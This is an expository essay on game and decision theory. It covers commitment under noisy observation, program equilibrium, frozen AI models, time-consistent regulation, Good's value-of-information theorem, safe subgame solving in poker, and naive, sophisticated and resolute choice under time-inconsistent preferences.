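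Huck and Müller had students play the game, paying leaders 1.6 times the table's payoffs in German marks. Each condition had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against changing partners. With 1% noise, the number playing Down rose from 13 in the first round to 19 (95%) in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14 (70%). The equilibrium near commitment predicts 99% and 90%, so the last-round results were close to it with 1% noise and well below it with 10%. In both conditions, behaviour moved away from Bagwell's prediction over the five rounds, though the samples were small and the rounds few.

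A cost of observing the leader can have the same effect as noise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower saw nothing. A follower that is sure of Down has no reason to pay for the check, and a leader that expects no check plays Up. The paper finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium with randomised play that fully preserves this value in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

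In Bagwell's game, the noisy report is the follower's only evidence of what the leader has done. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study zero-sum games in which the follower instead knows the leader's binding policy exactly but sees its action only through noise. Applied to the leader example, this arrangement reverses Bagwell's result. A follower that knows the leader has bound itself to Down plays Right regardless of the report, and the leader gets 3. Noise even raises the leader's payoff. With a 1% error rate, the leader can bind itself to play Down 99% of the time, and the follower is still willing to play Right after either report, so the leader gets 3.01. In general, the leader gets 3 plus the error rate, up to 3.5 when the report is uninformative. Someone who wants to rely on an AI agent therefore gains much more from trustworthy information about its policy than from slightly noisy observations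 of its actions.

### Contracts that rivals cannot read

Few leaders own a machine that they can't reset, but a leader can also commit by signing a contract. Suppose the leader promises to pay a third party 1.5 if it plays Up. Up then gives the leader 0.5 or 2.5, and Down gives it 1 or 3, so Down is better whatever the follower does. A follower that has seen the contract plays Right, and the leader gets 3 without paying the third party. In a presentation by Kockesen, an incumbent deters entry in the same way, with a contract that makes accommodating the entrant expensive.

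The contract has to stay in force until the leader acts. Once the follower has settled on Right, the leader could offer the third party 0.5 to cancel the contract. The third party would get 0.5 instead of nothing, and the leader would get 3.5 instead of 3. A follower that foresees this plays Left.

The contract also has to be visible to the follower. If the follower can't read it, the leader gains 1 by leaving the clause out, so the follower assumes there is no such clause. Katz (1991) observes in *Game-Playing Agents* that the players in most economically important games are agents acting for someone else. He argues that hidden contracts with these agents can't work as commitments, as far as equilibrium outcomes go, if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of getting an agent to work and sharing risk with it, and that the agent and its principal have the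 same preferences over income and effort.

Katz adds that these conditions typically fail, and a clause written for internal reasons may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a company that can't see how hard its negotiator works might pay her for each deal she closes. A rival who has never read her contract can guess this and expect her to settle quickly. So a hidden constraint can influence others if they know of a reason for it other than influencing them.

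### Programs that read each other

If the players are computer programs, each could read the others' policies directly. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Every player submits a program, each program receives the text of the others as input, and then the programs act. The programs form an equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

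Tennenholtz's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so ordinary play ends at 1 each. If both instead submit the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect", they get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can support, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against opponents set on harming it. This includes bad outcomes such as mutual defection, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

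*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes a widespread intuition that players who could see each other's strategies would cooperate, and examines whether it is correct. One difficulty is that the rule "cooperate with anyone who follows this rule" is circular, because it refers to itself. Tennenholtz's program avoids this by comparing the text of the two players' programs, without working out how either would behave.

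That trick also makes the result hard to apply to a deployed AI system. A single changed character turns cooperation into defection, so the two sides have to agree on an exact text beforehand. For a language model, the text would have to cover everything that affects its actions, including the weights, the operator's instructions, the tools and the settings for random sampling. Each side would also need proof that the system it inspected is the one that will act. Without identical texts, each side has to predict the other's behaviour, and nobody can do that reliably by reading billions of weights. Running the other program doesn't always work either, because two programs that each start by running the other never finish. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* expects that computer systems could be much better than today's negotiators at making their workings legible and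 at making conditional commitments. It gives this as a reason to study such games and doesn't claim to describe existing systems.

### Who is bound when a developer freezes a model?

Freezing a model means that its developer stops changing its weights. The frozen model has a fixed policy, but whether this commits anyone depends on what the policy contains.

A frozen program may still compute its best action each time it has to move. In the leader example, such a program plays Up, and a follower that reads its code plays Left. Freezing the program commits it only to keep choosing this way, so it gets 2, the same as a leader that made no commitment. For the program to get 3, the developer would have to freeze one that plays Down even though Up has a higher payoff.

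Instructions cause a similar problem. Suppose the coding agent's frozen policy is to test everything before shipping unless its operator tells it to skip the test. A client who has seen it test a hundred times may think it is committed to testing, but the client is relying on the operator not to tell it to skip. If the operator adds one line to its instructions, the agent stops testing without any change to its policy, which included the exception from the start.

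A developer that freezes a model's weights has only made a plan, because it can still retrain, replace or withdraw the model. Outsiders who want to hold the developer to that plan need something more, such as a law, a contract with penalties, or a third party that runs its own copy. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't take back the copies, but anyone who has a copy can modify it.

Fixing a policy before deployment can bind the model without binding the developer, and the model need not have agreed to it or even know about it. Often it binds neither of them in the way that matters to an outsider. This lack of commitment does no harm if the developer will never want to change the policy.

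### A planner's reasons to leave its own best rule

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a planner can want to abandon the best rule even if its aims stay the same and it learns nothing new. The leader's table fits one of their examples, inflation. The leader is a central bank that chooses high inflation (Up) or low inflation (Down), and the follower is the workers and firms, who set wages expecting high inflation (Left) or low inflation (Right). Expected low inflation is worth 3 to the bank, and expected high inflation is worth 2. But once workers and firms have set low wages, surprise inflation raises employment and is worth 4, so the bank prefers to break its best rule, which is to keep inflation low. Workers and firms foresee this and set high wages, and the bank ends up with 2.

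This case doesn't contradict the theorem that an ex ante optimal policy remains optimal as the agent carries it out, because the theorem applies only when nobody reacts to the policy itself, and here the public does. If the bank's policy is to inflate once wages are low, the public never sets low wages, so the bank never reaches that point. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a planner facing people who form expectations about its policy shouldn't choose the best action afresh at each date, and they argued for rules that are hard to change.

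In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon. In their model, a firm, such as an AI company, scales up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful, and can't scale it back down. Everyone learns about the technology as it grows and as time passes, but the firm may learn more than the regulator. The firm takes more risk than society would like because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.

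Their rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it has learned so far. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't and scales up to the cap, as the regulator would have done. If the firm scales more slowly, it is waiting for information, and they show that this doesn't make society worse off.

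A rule is time-consistent if, after any history, the regulator cannot replace the rest of it with one that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo list several ways a rule can fail this test. The firm may speed up or stop to influence later rules, the regulator may learn that it does not face the kinds of firm the rule was meant to guard against, or the regulator may lose the incentive to follow through once the technology has grown. They prove that, when the technology has finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best guarantee over both learning and preferences. A rule that also rewarded the firm for approaching the cap would fail because the regulator could later make society better off by removing the reward, so that a firm with private bad news would stop early.

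This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the firm's payoff always rises with society's. The firm may lose 1 when society loses 4, or gain 10 when society gains 4, but it never profits from an outcome that harms society. The second is that time consistency requires only that no replacement be better in every case, so a regulator with a confident guess about which firm it faces, or one under political pressure to let the technology grow, could still want to raise the cap.

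### When the agent would keep its word anyway

The central bank needs a commitment because it will want to break its rule. An agent with no such temptation may still have reason to bind itself if others are unsure what it will do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse a robot built to maintain people's power, measured by how well people could attain a wide range of possible goals. The people in their model can see how the robot has behaved so far, but not its policy.

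Suppose someone wants to deliver a parcel. A direct route always works if a robot later opens a gate, and fails otherwise. A detour works 60% of the time without the robot's help. The robot would open the gate even if it had not bound itself to do so. If the person thinks there is only an even chance that it will, they take the detour and succeed 60% of the time. If the robot binds itself to open the gate and the person knows this, they take the direct route and always succeed.

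Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for a robot that can bind itself at the start to any policy that doesn't randomise. Binding itself to the policy it would have followed anyway is at least as good as binding itself to any other, and usually better than staying free. The leader in the earlier example, however, has to bind itself to an action it would otherwise avoid. Because the robot has no reason to go back on its policy, announcing the policy would work just as well if the person believed the announcement. In the proof, the person doesn't believe it, because they give some probability to every action that the robot hasn't made impossible.

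In another model, the robot binds itself to carry out an order once the person has confirmed it a set number of times. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and values the outcome 1% less with each step of delay, obeying at once gives a discounted chance of about 0.89 of getting what they want. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, and asking for two gives slightly less than that.

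The general result covers one perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the action it rates highest, although Heitzig and Potham recommend a robot that maximises less strictly, in case its measure of power is wrong. The proof also assumes that the robot can bind itself and that the person can tell when it has. A deployed model can't guarantee either condition by its own choice, because its operator can change its instructions and its developer can replace it.

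## What happens to information that arrives after the policy is fixed?

A policy fixed in advance can still respond to new information, as the coding agent's does when it ships after a pass and holds after a fail. A lone agent that meets the conditions of the equivalence theorem therefore loses nothing by fixing its policy. One of those conditions is that the designer foresaw every observation. Fixing the policy can be a disadvantage when there are other players or when something happens that the designer didn't foresee.

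### Why free information cannot hurt a lone agent

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

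Write f(a, e) for the part of the expected payoff that comes from taking action a when the observation turns out to be e. To compute it, take each state of the world, multiply its prior probability by the probability of e in that state and by the payoff of a there, and add up the results. An agent that doesn't look must take one action whatever e is, so it gets

the largest, over actions a, of Σ f(a, e)

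An agent that looks can take the best action for each e, so it gets

Σ [ the largest, over actions a, of f(a, e) ]

Both sums run over the possible observations. Each term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term for any single action, so the second sum is at least as large as the first.

Suppose the coding agent could run its perfect test without reducing its payoff. Shipping contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the expected payoff when the test passes and 0.3 × (-20) = -6 when it fails, while holding contributes 0. Without the test, the agent expects the larger of 7 − 6 and 0, which is 1. With the test, it ships only on a pass and expects 7 + 0 = 7. The difference of 6 is the value of information, the most payoff the agent should give up to run the test. This value would be 0 if no result could change the agent's choice. For the unreliable test, which passes 90% of good code and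 20% of bad code, the value is 4.1.

By the equivalence theorem, the agent can also choose its responses in advance, as a rule that maps observations to actions. One such rule is to ignore the observation, so an agent that makes the observation keeps every option it would have had without it.

Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem, as usually stated, is false. In one of his cases, a reader would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but she can first look up who the villain is. If she does, she will prefer to read the biography, so the free information makes her worse off. The proof assumes that reading the novel has the same payoff whether or not she has looked, but knowing the villain makes the novel less enjoyable. A decision tree can represent the case correctly by giving different payoffs to the outcomes after she looks, but then looking isn't free.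 Some of Schwarz's other cases involve someone who predicts whether the agent will look. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem, which requires precise probabilities, does not extend to agents with imprecise ones.

### When the plan itself gives something away

In a game, learning more can leave a player worse off, because the other players take into account what it knows. This can happen even when the player learns only its own plan.

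von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, illustrate this with a job applicant who is strong or weak with equal probability. She knows which, and sends the company either an eager letter or a generic one. The company sees only the letter, then accepts or rejects her. The letters cost nothing, and the payoffs, with the applicant's first, are:

| | Accept | Reject |
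|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| Weak applicant | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

Before the game, a mediator whom both players trust draws a complete policy to recommend to each player from a publicly known distribution. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator gives each player its entire policy at the start, and neither player gains by deviating from it.

Up-front advice is useless in this game. An applicant who has read her whole policy knows the same about the company's likely response whether she turns out strong or weak. Both types want to be accepted, so both send whichever letter has the better chance, and both are accepted with the same probability α. Compared with rejecting, the company gains 4 by accepting a strong applicant and loses 6 by accepting a weak one. Its average payoff is therefore 6 + 0.5 × 4α − 0.5 × 6α = 6 − α. It can get 6 by rejecting everyone, so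 α must be 0, which gives the applicant 0 and the company 6.

The mediator can put each instruction in a sealed envelope, which a player opens only on reaching the information set it is for. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) works through a scheme of this kind. A coin toss makes one of the two letters a password. The company's envelopes hold instructions to accept the password and reject the other letter. The envelope for a strong applicant holds an instruction to send the password, and the one for a weak applicant holds an instruction to send a letter picked by a second coin toss.

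A strong applicant is sure of acceptance if she obeys, so she does. A weak applicant has an even chance of acceptance with either letter, so obeying and switching are each worth 3 to her. When the company's envelope contains an instruction to reject, the applicant is certainly weak, so rejecting is worth 6 to the company and accepting is worth 0. When the instruction is to accept, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, so accepting is worth about 6.67 and rejecting is worth 6. Both therefore obey, and the applicant averages 3.5 and the company 6.5.

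The mediator could have used the same coin tosses and policies up front, but the scheme would then fail because a weak applicant could read what she was supposed to send if strong, and send that. She would promise not to read that line, but the company has no reason to believe her. The envelopes have the same weakness if nothing stops a weak applicant from opening the one marked "strong".

Von Stengel and Forges call the second arrangement an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. Under the definition, which *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) still uses, a player can depart by following all advice until it receives a particular recommendation at a particular information set, then acting however it likes for the rest of the game. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can raise its expected payoff this way, at any information set or after any recommendation.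 Any up-front equilibrium also meets this condition, because a player who has seen less of its policy has fewer ways to gain by departing.

Later advice can also be easier to compute. In two-player games without chance moves, von Stengel and Forges describe all the move-by-move equilibria with a polynomial number of constraints, so finding the best one is tractable. Finding the best up-front equilibrium in the same games is NP-hard. Cheval and colleagues study games with chance moves and any number of players, and ask whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold. This problem is NP-complete for move-by-move advice but PSPACE-hard for up-front advice, which most computer scientists think is worse. Their proof uses games in which the best up-front scheme has to randomise over exponentially many combinations of policies.

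### A guess that depends on the road not taken

In a game with hidden information, an agent can end up with a bad strategy if it observes where it is in the game and then solves only what is left, ignoring the rest of the tree to save computation. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain why in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, using a game they call Coin Toss.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only one of two players, the holder, sees it. The holder can either sell the coin or play. Selling gains the holder $0.50 if the coin shows heads and loses $0.50 if it shows tails. If the holder plays, the other player guesses the side, and the holder loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The guesser's payoff is always the negative of the holder's.

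If the guesser says heads with probability h, playing is worth 1 − 2h dollars to the holder when the coin shows heads and 2h − 1 when it shows tails. At h = 1/4, these are $0.50 and -$0.50, the same as selling, so the holder averages 0. The guesser can't push that average lower, because the holder can get 0 by always selling. At any other h, the holder can average more than 0. For example, if the guesser always says heads, the holder can sell on heads and play on tails, which averages $0.75.

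Swapping the two sale prices changes the right h to 3/4, even though the guesser's part of the game has the same two points, guesses and payoffs as before. The only difference is in a sale that the holder has already turned down by the time the guesser chooses.

Judging at the moment of acting doesn't help the guesser. If she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, every guess has the same expected payoff, so she has no reason to choose 1/4. If she thinks heads is even slightly more likely, she does best by saying heads every time, which the holder can exploit. A lone agent with perfect recall can get its beliefs from the chance probabilities, but the guesser's beliefs depend on which coins the holder plays, and that depends on how she guesses. Hidden information therefore makes backward induction and local reasoning unworkable, which Farina lists among the main difficulties of such games.

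### Re-solving a part without weakening the whole

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for anyone to solve the whole game beforehand. Poker programs instead computed a rough policy, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint, for a simplified game and refined it one subgame at a time during play. "Subgame" has a looser meaning here than in Selten's test, because a subgame can begin with several decision points that a player cannot tell apart.

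The blueprint for Coin Toss is deliberately poor. The holder plays 3/4 of the coins that show heads and 1/2 of those that show tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits and pays the holder $1. The holder therefore earns an average of $0 by playing heads and $0.50 by playing tails. A holder who knows this sells heads, plays tails and averages $0.50.

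Revising the guesser's policy on the assumption that the holder has followed the blueprint makes the guesser easier to beat. Under that assumption, heads has probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, so the guesser's best reply is always to say heads. This raises what the holder can win from $0.50 to $0.75. Brown and Sandholm call the method unsafe.

A safe method, called resolving, takes three steps:

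1. Compute the most the holder could get by playing against the blueprint, for each side of the coin. Here it is 0 for heads and $0.50 for tails.
2. Set up a small auxiliary game. A fair coin toss starts it, and the holder sees the coin and either takes the amount from step 1 or enters the guessing.
3. Solve that game, use the guesser's part of the solution, and throw the holder's part away.

Giving the holder the option to walk away replaces an assumption about how the holder has behaved. The guesser could always keep to the blueprint, which would give the holder exactly the amounts offered for walking away, so no solution gives the holder more. If the guesser never forfeits, any h from 1/2 to 3/4 qualifies, but so does the blueprint, so resolving may not improve on it.

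Maxmargin, a stricter version, maximizes the holder's smallest loss from entering. Reach solving also accounts for what the holder gave up on the way. Under the blueprint, playing a coin that shows heads is worth $0, while selling it brings in $0.50. The guesser can therefore let the value of playing heads rise to $0.50 without making it more attractive than selling, and guard more closely against tails. A further variant replaces the amounts in step 1 with estimates of their values if both sides played well, which in Coin Toss are $0.50 and -$0.50.

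Applied to the blueprint, with a sale that ends the game at the stated price, the methods give:

| Method | Probability of guessing heads | Most the holder can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | $0.75 |
| Resolving, without forfeits | 1/2 to 3/4 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with reach | 1/2 | $0.25 |
| Resolving with exact estimates | 1/4 | 0 |

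(At one point Brown and Sandholm give the ideal guess as 3/4 heads, but their payoffs require 1/4.)

Only the last method finds the right answer, and how safe it is depends on how accurate the estimates are. They can be surprisingly accurate. In one poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting first-player policy by 112 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Yet the abstraction's estimate of the second player's expected winnings under perfect play was 35 thousandths, close to the true value of 37.

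Solving again at run time is also a policy, and the guesser has to judge it as one. Suppose that after the holder plays, a public coin toss leads to one of two identical guessing games, and the blueprint says heads and tails equally often in both. Always saying tails in only the first game is harmless. It makes that game worth $1 to a holder with heads, but the holder reaches it only half the time, so playing is worth $0.50, the same as selling. If the guesser reasons the same way whenever she reaches the second game, playing heads is worth $1 and the holder can exploit her policy. She must therefore divide the slack between the two games, even though she reaches only one of them.

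Unsafe solving gave uneven results in larger poker games. With the finest card grouping in one small game, a perfect opponent could win 9.1 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the blueprint but only 0.55 after unsafe solving, the best result of any method tested. In a version with more bet sizes, unsafe solving raised the opponent's potential winnings from 41 to 397, while resolving cut them to 23 and the best variant with estimates cut them to about 9. Brown and Sandholm also solved again when an opponent made a bet missing from the blueprint, instead of treating a $101 bet, for example, as a $100 bet. Libratus, the program that beat leading professionals in 2017, used these techniques.

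Later research has moved beyond poker and games with a winner and a loser. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) applies the idea to a mediator's move-by-move advice, using a modified version of the job applicant's game. In 2025, Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm presented Obscuro, a program for a form of chess in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Subgames in poker stay manageable because the bets are public. Almost nothing is public in this chess variant, so Obscuro searches without listing every position consistent with the players' common knowledge.

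### Results that nobody listed

Poker has a complete rule book, so even a bet missing from the blueprint is a known possibility. Suppose instead that the coding agent's test hangs, which the designer never considered. Her table gives both "ship if passed, otherwise hold" and "hold if failed, otherwise ship" a score of 6, because they lead to the same action whether the test passes or fails. When the test hangs, however, the first policy holds and the second ships.

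Whether shipping or holding is better depends on what a hang indicates. If good code is as likely to hang as bad code, shipping is worth 0 on average, after the test fee, and holding is worth -1. If only bad code hangs, shipping is worth -21. The designer's prior can't settle this because it leaves out hanging, and Bayes' rule can't condition on an event outside the prior. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) proposes an extension of Bayesian updating that lets the new beliefs cover a richer set of possibilities than the old ones. Such a rule helps an agent that can still revise its beliefs when something unforeseen happens, but it can't add a missing instruction to a policy that is already fixed.

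Good's theorem also fails when an agent is unaware of some possibilities. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can then have negative value, even if the agent's prior is correct about everything it is aware of. Observations can also change which possibilities the agent is aware of, and the agent misreads what that change reveals.

### Pollock's objection to ranking plans

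The philosopher John Pollock thought the idea of a best plan was a problem even before new information arrives. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock 2003) considers an office robot that must deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivering to the first office is worth 10 and delivering to the second is worth 8. The first plan looks better. But recharging the battery is worth another 5, so delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13, and this plan also competes with the first. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 15, but a plan that adds another errand can beat that. If a plan is acceptable only when no competitor has a higher expected value, almost no plan is ever acceptable.

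One reply is to add the recharge to both plans or to neither, so that the comparison is fair. That works if the errands don't interact. But Pollock argues that an agent must sometimes consider errands together to see its best option, as when a truck could carry a load of gold and a load of silver together but would do better to make two trips. An agent can't know in advance which errands to leave out of the comparison.

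The objection disappears for universal plans, which say what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence, because nothing can extend them and any two of them compete. A universal plan is a complete policy for a tree that contains the agent's whole future, and Pollock argues that no real agent could construct one. An agent that distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties faces 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than his figure of 10⁷⁸ for the elementary particles in the universe. He says that a theory of how real agents should decide can't require the impossible. Compact descriptions of a policy help, but he doubts that they help enough.

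He allows an exception for small, closed problems that have short horizons and few actions, or goals that don't interact. The coding agent's tree represents such a problem, so its ranking of policies stands. The objection applies to the decision to use that tree, which leaves out everything else the agent could do while a test runs.

In Pollock's alternative, the agent keeps a master plan, which merges everything it currently intends, and improves it piece by piece. The agent should make a change whenever it would raise the plan's expected value. A single change can delete some parts and add others, so the agent can replace one trip with two. When the time comes to act, the agent follows the best master plan it has, which need not be the best possible one.

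### Choosing the program instead of the plan

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian fix a machine and a class of environments, then ask which program would give the highest expected utility when run on that machine in those environments. They call such a program bounded optimal. They don't need a separate penalty for computation time, because the environment keeps changing while the program computes, so a slow program already scores worse.

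The best program may leave most of its decisions until run time. Suppose 10% of the coding agent's tests end in some unexpected way, unrelated to whether the code is good. A program that holds whenever this happens gets −1 in those runs and averages 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 = 5.3 overall. Another program investigates, which loses 2 to delay but reveals whether the code is good. It averages 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4 in those runs and 5.8 overall. The designer can prefer the second program without listing what might go wrong, though she needs some idea of how often things go wrong and how well the program investigates. A program that prepared for every possible surprise before starting would carry out thousands of investigations and use very few of them.

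Choosing among programs that fit on the agent's machine answers Pollock's first complaint. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one scores as high as any other. Each program governs the agent's whole run, so any two are alternatives, and adding an errand to one produces either another program already in the comparison or one that doesn't fit on the machine. This choice also answers half of the second complaint, since the agent never has to do anything its machine can't.

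The other half of the problem falls to the designer, who has to find the program. Even if the program is limited to 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ situations Pollock thought hopeless. If an agent can't be required to do the impossible, neither can the designer. Russell and Subramanian construct optimal programs only for restricted settings, with automated mail sorting as their example. They also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently complex problems. Both standards take the environments as given, so a program can meet either one and still do badly in a kind of environment the designer left out.

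Pollock's rule also has gaps. It specifies when to accept a change but not which changes to consider, a choice he admits is complex, and it doesn't account for the time the agent spends evaluating them. Under bounded optimality, a designer can at least ask whether an agent should plan his way, because his planner is itself a program. The question matters because in Coin Toss, unsafe solving picks the best guess given its beliefs every time it runs and still loses more than the blueprint. In practice, a designer can compare the few programs she has, keep the one that scores best and replace it when she finds a better one, which applies Pollock's rule to programs instead of plans.

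## What if the agent ranks plans differently once it has begun?

Pollock's agent changes its master plan when it finds a better one. An agent can also abandon a plan without finding a better one or learning anything unexpected, because it now ranks the same options differently. The theorem that choosing once is as good as choosing at every step assumes stable expected-utility preferences, which rules this out. Without that assumption, choosing once and choosing at every step can give different results, even for a lone agent with a perfect memory.

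### A task that looks worse tomorrow

Suppose an agent can do a task tomorrow that gives a reward of -6 that day and 8 the day after. The agent has a present bias of 0.5, which means it counts today's rewards in full and all later rewards at half. Today, the task is worth 0.5 × (-6) + 0.5 × 8 = 1, so the agent plans to do it. Tomorrow, the -6 counts in full and the task is worth -6 + 0.5 × 8 = -2, so the agent skips it.

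If the agent compares complete policies at the start, doing the task is worth 1 more than skipping it. If it reasons backward from its last decision, it finds that it will skip the task. The normal form and the extensive form therefore give different answers, even though the problem has one agent, two policies and no chance moves.

People show similar reversals. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) reports that many people would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Economists often explain this by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 plus a constant times the delay. If the constant is 1 per week, $50 in three weeks is worth 50/4 = 12.5, less than $20 now. Three years earlier, the $50 is worth about 0.31 and the $20 about 0.13, so the person prefers the $50.

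### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Robert Strotz analysed this kind of inconsistency in 1955, and later writers distinguish several ways an agent might deal with it. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, works with three:

- A naive agent picks the plan it currently ranks highest and starts on it, without asking whether it will finish. It may pick a different plan at the next step.
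- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by backward induction and picks the best plan that it would actually follow.
- A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when it would now prefer a different action. Edward McClennen introduced this idea in 1990.

A small fee shows how they differ. Suppose the agent can do the task only if it pays 0.4 today to book some equipment.

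| Agent | Books today | Does the task | Value by today's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | No | -0.4 |
| Sophisticated | No | No | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with a penalty available | Yes | Yes | 0.6 |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | 0.6 |

The naive agent expects 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, but it skips the task and loses its fee. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would skip the task, so it doesn't book. In the third row, it can also sign an agreement today to pay 3 tomorrow if it skips the task. Skipping would then be worth −3 tomorrow and doing the task −2, so it signs, books and does the task. Any penalty above 2 would work. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing they would otherwise drink it in the evening. A naive agent would pay nothing to bind itself in this way because it expects to keep to its plan anyway.

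If the task were available every day, the naive agent would put it off forever, each day expecting to do it the next day. Without a penalty, the sophisticated agent would never do it either, but it would know this from the start.

The resolute agent does as well as one with a penalty and doesn't need the agreement. But the table uses today's weights, and the resolute agent makes itself worse off by 2 by tomorrow's weights. It therefore needs a reason to act on a ranking it no longer has. Huntley and Troffaes suggest that a planner could accept a complete plan made at the start only where the planner can't reconsider it, for example because other people carry out the instructions.

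### A sure million after a risky start

The second reversal can happen without any delay. Suppose an agent has an 89% chance of getting nothing. Otherwise, it chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Before the agent knows whether it will get to choose, planning to gamble gives it a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the sure million gives it an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people would prefer to gamble when planning, but would take the sure million once they got to choose. The pattern comes from examples that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

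No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the agent on the branch compares 10/11 × u($5 million) with u($1 million). At the start, it compares 0.10 × u($5 million) with 0.11 × u($1 million), which is the same comparison with both sides multiplied by 0.11.

An agent could have both preferences if it gave extra weight to certainty. Suppose it values $1 million at 10 and $5 million at 12, and adds 2 to any option whose outcome is certain. At the start, neither plan has a certain outcome, so the plan to gamble is worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 and the plan to take the million is worth 0.11 × 10 = 1.1. On the branch, the gamble is worth about 10.9 and the sure million is worth 10 + 2 = 12.

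If this agent is naive, a broker can exploit it. Suppose the agent will receive the sure million on the branch unless it changes its instructions, and the broker charges $100 for each change. The agent pays $100 at the start to switch to the gamble and, if it reaches the branch, pays another $100 to switch back. Either way, it ends up at least $100 poorer than if it had never traded. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second change and so not make the first, while a resolute agent would make the first and refuse the second.

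### Should risks that are already over still count?

Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that an agent with Allais's preferences must break either consistency or consequentialism. As Huntley and Troffaes describe these principles, consistency requires the agent to choose at any point in a decision tree as it would if the tree began there, and consequentialism requires it to choose the same gambles from any two trees that offer the same set of gambles.

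The argument uses three decision trees. In the first, the agent chooses immediately between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. In the second, the agent first faces an 89% chance of getting nothing. If it avoids that outcome, it chooses between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and $1 million for certain. The third tree contains only this later choice. An agent that chooses the gamble on $5 million in the first tree must, by consequentialism, do the same in the second, because both trees offer the same two gambles overall. By consistency, it must then do the same in the third. But an agent with Allais's preferences takes the certain $1 million there.

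The same steps work for other gambles and probabilities. They lead to the independence axiom, under which combining two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which is better. Hammond's principles also require the agent to rank all gambles in one order, with ties allowed. If small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference, these conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility.

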